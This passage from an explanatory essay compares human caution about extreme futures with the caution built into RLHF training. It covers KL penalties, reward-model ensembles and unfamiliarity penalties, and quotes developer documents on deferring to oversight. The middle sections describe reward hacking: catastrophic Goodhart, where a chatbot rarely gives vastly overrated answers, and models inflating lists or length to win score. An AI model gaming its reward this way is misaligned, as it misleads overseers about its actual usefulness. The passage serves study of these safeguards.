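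Doubt about the guarantee is a particular problem here. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, supporters of life extension gave it an average likelihood rating of about 90, compared with about 40 among students and 45 among online workers. The supporters also considered it far more ethical than the students did. Disbelief might make people like the idea less, or disliking it might make them quicker to call it impossible. Donner and colleagues found that among people who had first chosen a lifespan of 85, 72% of those with some interest in science changed their answer once full health was guaranteed, compared with 42% of those with none. This fits the idea that trust in the guarantee matters, though the second group had only 31 people.

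The lifespan surveys are also better evidence of people's hopes for themselves than of their attitude to a society in which everyone lives much longer, because the guarantee of good health covers only one person. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey that Donner and colleagues discuss, 51% of Americans thought radically slower ageing would be bad for society, and 41% thought it would be good. Donner and colleagues recommend testing whether a promise of good health would reverse this result too, but no one has yet done so.

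*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a British survey in which 198 people chose between possible future worlds with different populations. When the choice was between 2 million people living to 100 and 64 million living to 75, 69% preferred the smaller population, although the larger one would have 24 times as many years of life in total. The preference for longer lives began to reverse at about 150 years. When the smaller population lived to 200, only 52% preferred it to a larger population with shorter lives.

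A penalty that starts near the edge of human experience would produce this pattern. So would diminishing returns, if people think the years after 150 add less to a life than the first hundred. Respondents who could not picture a 200-year life may have answered almost at random, which would also bring the result close to 50%. Telling these explanations apart would require asking respondents how good they thought the two-hundredth year would be and how sure they were.

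### Good properties and unappealing utopias

The surveys on machines and lifespans change one feature of life at a time. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future, instead collected descriptions of entire ideal societies, added some new ones, and asked several hundred people to rate them. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that none reached an average of 4 on a 5-point scale. Yet *Visualizing Utopia* reports that people gave at least 4.5 to single properties such as the absence of hunger, violent conflict or discrimination.

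People approve of each improvement on its own but like a world less once it contains many changes at once, which is what we would expect if caution about extreme outcomes is a human value. Karnofsky thinks most people are conservative in a broad sense, and that utopias put them off by seeming alien, dull and uniform.

But dullness and uniformity are ordinary defects, and they would lower V even in a familiar world. Karnofsky also describes how readers imagine defects that aren't in the text. The summary of *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel about a planned community, describes four-hour workdays and plenty of time for music and tennis, but Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. On the epistemic reading, this is a sensible response, because a short description of a complicated world could leave out much of what is wrong with that world.

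The highest-rated utopia fits the epistemic reading less well. Its description gave almost no detail about daily life, only that people were free, wealthy and fulfilled and could do whatever they wanted if they did not interfere with others. If missing detail made respondents suspicious, they should have rated this world poorly. Perhaps they filled the gaps with the parts of their own lives that they liked, so the world seemed both familiar and good. They may also have taken the promise that everyone is fulfilled as a guarantee that life there would be good.

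The survey is weaker than the other evidence. Karnofsky concedes that it may have been "pretty goofy", and he wrote some of the descriptions that respondents rated. The single properties and the complete utopias also differ in content, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of strangeness.

Karnofsky then arranged possible utopias from conservative to radical. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, and the most radical is a state of permanent, maximum pleasure. In the worlds between them, people no longer need to work for food or medicine but still compete, fall in love and argue about art. Karnofsky expected the conservative utopias to seem not good enough and the radical ones to seem too risky, but the survey did not test this range.

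A survey could usefully test whether people dislike extreme worlds in themselves or because they suspect something is wrong with them. Respondents could rate each described world, say what they thought was wrong with it, and then rate it again assuming those faults were absent. Some might run out of faults to name and still prefer a world closer to their own. That preference would be better evidence that caution is a human value than a low average score, which may only mean that the description was short.

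Karnofsky considers it "entirely justified" to resist a very different world that one has not reached through a series of smaller steps. Such steps let people check their estimates, but also let them get used to what they find. Either effect would raise approval, so a survey that followed people through the steps would need to record what they expected at each stage as well as whether they approved.

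## Which kind of caution present AI systems have

Surveys provide only indirect evidence of why people avoid extreme outcomes. Some of the caution in AI systems is easier to explain because it comes from formulas that engineers wrote. Anyone can check whether a term in such a formula shrinks as the system learns more about what people want.

Many of these formulas are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgment, the chatbot can find answers that score well but that people would judge poor, which engineers call reward hacking.

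### The charge for departing from a reference model

The usual safeguard keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, typically the same chatbot before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

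KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over all possible answers. It is zero if the chatbot gives every answer exactly as often as the reference model does, and it grows as the chatbot favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the charge for each unit of divergence.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000 and an unusual one once. The reward model scores the ordinary answer 1 and the unusual one 2. A chatbot that always gave the unusual answer would have a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If β is 0.2, the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the 1 point gained. The best compromise is found by multiplying each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The chatbot then gives the unusual answer 13% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would do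 so 96% of the time.

Suppose thousands of new comparisons confirm that people prefer the unusual answer by exactly this much. The scores stay the same, so the chatbot still gives that answer only 13% of the time. A KL penalty with a fixed β therefore acts like a value placed on familiarity.

Designers justify the penalty for diverging from the reference model by doubts about the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from the reward model's errors, by keeping the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If that is the purpose, the penalty should fall as the reward model improves. Engineers can lower β, the penalty's weight, whenever they have a better reward model, so the caution can respond to evidence, but only through their decisions. Some training methods instead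 adjust β automatically to hold the divergence near a target, which keeps the chatbot about equally far from the reference model however accurate the reward model is.

The rule for the best compromise has the same form as Bayes' rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In Bayesian learning, each independent observation multiplies in another factor, so the prior matters less as observations accumulate. But with a fixed β, the prior has as much influence after a million comparisons as after a hundred.

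The penalty for departing from the reference model is also a poor measure of how extreme an outcome is, because it compares texts rather than their consequences. A plan to abolish sleep would receive a small penalty if the reference model often wrote such plans, while a harmless poem in a very odd style could receive a large one. The penalty is also calculated only during training, not when a finished chatbot answers, so it can affect how the chatbot evaluates a drastic plan only through tendencies learned in training.

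### What the charge cannot prevent

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Their construction modifies the reference model so that it more often gives answers that the reward model overrates by more than some large number t. These answers have a combined frequency of c/t, and the other answers keep their relative frequencies. The average score rises by at least about c, because errors above t that occur a fraction c/t of the time contribute more than c to the average.

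The table shows the divergence for c = 10. In one column, the chance that an error exceeds x falls as 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. In the other, it falls as e^(−x), which is light-tailed:

| Error of the overrated answers | How often the chatbot gives them | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

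With a heavy tail, the chatbot gains ten points for almost no KL penalty by giving a vastly overrated answer once in a thousand times. It otherwise answers as the reference model would, so its real usefulness hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The value reading's penalty, c·d(x), penalizes each extreme outcome for its own distance. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, and the score can grow much faster than that.

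The theorem shows that such chatbots exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes usefulness grow without limit.

Researchers tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. If 1% of a chatbot's responses were the highest-scoring text they found, the chatbot would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed worse cases.

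Light tails alone don't ensure safety either. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that heavily optimizing answers for a reward model's score made them worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors were related to usefulness in those experiments, for example because whatever earns an undeserved high score also makes the answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

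### Penalties for disagreement

Engineers can instead train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, gives the general form as r̂ − λs, where r̂ is the estimated reward, s is a measure of uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. A common choice for s is the variance of the models' scores.

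Suppose an unusual answer scores 3 on average with a standard deviation of 2, an ordinary answer reliably scores 2, and λ is 0.5. Subtracting λ times the variance gives the unusual answer an adjusted score of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the ordinary answer scores higher. If new comparisons reduce the standard deviation to 1 without changing the average, the unusual answer's adjusted score rises to 2.5, which is higher than the ordinary answer's. Because this caution fades as data about such answers accumulate, it meets the evidence test for the epistemic reading.

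But doubt alone does not explain the minus sign. Hahami and colleagues derive two adjusted scores from the same beliefs. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they are

μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β.

The first method is to treat e^(r/β) as the chance that an answer is the right one and average that chance over the possible rewards. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, a possible high reward adds more than a possible low one takes away, so uncertainty raises the score. The second method is to imagine an adversary who can replace the designer's beliefs with more pessimistic ones but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of divergence from the originals. With β at 1, the unusual answer in the example scores 5 by the first method and 1 by the second.

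Choosing between them means choosing how to act under uncertainty, as the decision-rule reading describes. The second method is the rule that the ambiguity-averse agent used for the sleepless world, with β set to 50. The result approaches the plain average as β grows, and the lowest score from any of the reward models as β approaches zero. Inverse Reward Design uses the lowest score to make a robot avoid lava.

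In practice, the variance is hard to estimate. With five reward models, its standard error is about 71% of the variance itself.

### Where all the reward models are wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the best-known test of such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Within each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Their scores differed much more on answers from chatbots trained against one of them, especially when the reward models came from different starting models.

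The researchers then had reward models pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged whether each pick was better than a summary from the original chatbot:

| What picked the summary | Share judged better than the original |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that shared a starting model | 87.3% |
| Five with different starting models | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table used the plain average of their members' scores. Rules that subtracted a penalty when members disagreed did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task, but the average was usually the best rule or close to it. So most of the benefit seems to have come from better estimates, and little from caution itself.

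The ensembles failed where their members made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were written as lists, and people preferred them as often as they rejected them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

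The reward models shared an error because they had all extended the same pattern beyond their data. They therefore agreed, and a penalty for disagreement would have been small. The KL penalty still penalizes an answer that every reward model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found the two safeguards complementary. They also note that the KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that a chatbot should depart from the reference model where the improvement is certain.

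### Recent methods based on unfamiliarity

Other methods penalize unfamiliar answers directly instead of relying on disagreement between reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start with a chatbot that writes N answers to a problem and submits the one a reward model scores highest. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be a strange one that the reward model overrates. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. This network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract the size of its error from the answer's score.

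They tested this with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column uses whichever N suited the reward model best, and the others use 512 answers:

| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
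|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty recovered everything the extra search had lost on GSM8K and part of the loss on the other two sets. On those two, the system did best when it submitted the most typical answer without using the reward model. This probably works because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer to a problem, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. The result doesn't show that typical plans are best for society, where a good plan may have to be unusual.

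Yu and colleagues justify their penalty by uncertainty, but more evidence about what people want would not change it, because the second network never sees human ratings. Training that network on strange answers would shrink the penalty for them, even if nobody had checked whether the answers were good. This caution fades with exposure, much as a dislike of strange things does when experience makes them familiar.

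One of their comparisons suggests that this caution is still more than a dislike of novelty. Accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers was 81.0% when the second network learned to predict the reward model's internal response, but 74.9% at the best setting when it learned to predict a random network's output. Unfamiliarity was a more useful warning when it was measured on features that the reward model relies on.

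*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows how uncertainty about a reward model can lead to a fixed penalty per unit of distance from familiar answers. The paper assumes that the model's error on familiar answers is at most B, then calculates how large the error could be on an unfamiliar one. The penalty is √B times the answer's distance from the familiar ones. If better data reduced B to a quarter of its size, the penalty should halve. But if engineers set the weight once and never update it, the penalty stops reflecting the reward model's accuracy.

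Some methods reduce the influence of doubtful scores without penalizing strangeness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each score is and adjusts how much the chatbot learns from it. It reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also treats uncertainty as evidence that the reward signal is untrustworthy. These methods are closer to shrinkage, and so to the epistemic reading, but they still depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty.

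### The reasons developers give

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave. These are relevant to drastic plans because they cover actions and their consequences, whereas a KL penalty applies to the wording of answers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic lets Claude reach unconventional conclusions in discussion, but wants it to keep a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. This fits the decision-rule reading best, because the caution applies to how Claude acts on its beliefs. Claude may believe that an unusual plan is good and still decline to carry it out.

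Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a moral conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a warning that its reasoning has gone wrong, even if the argument looks valid. This is the epistemic reading of caution. Suppose 1% of arguments for such conclusions are sound, and a careful check passes every sound argument but also 10% of the faulty ones. An argument that passes then has only about a 9% chance of being sound. Passing a second check would raise that to about 50% if the two checks made independent mistakes. But an agent that misses a flaw in its own argument will probably miss it again, so a second check of its own should raise its confidence much less.

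A third passage concerns autonomy, which Anthropic expects to widen as trust in AI systems grows. Anthropic gives high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because a model may have flawed values or limited knowledge without being aware of it. This passage also implies the epistemic reading, since a lasting value placed on familiarity would give no reason to relax later. But here the people overseeing Claude are the ones in doubt, and their doubt is mainly about Claude. A robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is confident in its own estimates, whereas Anthropic's policy is that Claude should keep deferring until people have grounds for confidence in it.

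A trained model may not have learned this distinction. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. A model could also learn to act conventionally without learning why, and would then be cautious out of habit.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI asks its models to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage that allows a model to consider how a user would respond to more information or time to think, and to raise the matter, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But the model should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to make. OpenAI also warns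 against a model that privately decides what future society should choose.

Applied to the sleep example, this means that a model 99% sure that people would vote to abolish sleep should still wait for the vote. More evidence about the sleepless world would be enough for the epistemic agent to go ahead, but not for this model. A real decision by the people concerned could be enough, however strange the result. The value agent would still count the strangeness against the result for as long as people minded it. The passage is closest to the decision-rule reading, and it gives consent a role that was missing from the approval calculation.

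It does not by itself stop a model from campaigning for the vote it wants, but another part of the Spec is relevant. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A campaign that made people approve of good and bad plans alike would weaken that ability.

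The revision also lets users override a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which was previously a root-level rule that they could not override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. A user who waives the rule gives permission only for themselves, but the side effects may affect other people.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is a drastic change that people have not approved but very probably would. If the drastic plan in an example is also harmful or unwanted, the example would not show a model which reason for refusing it should prevail.
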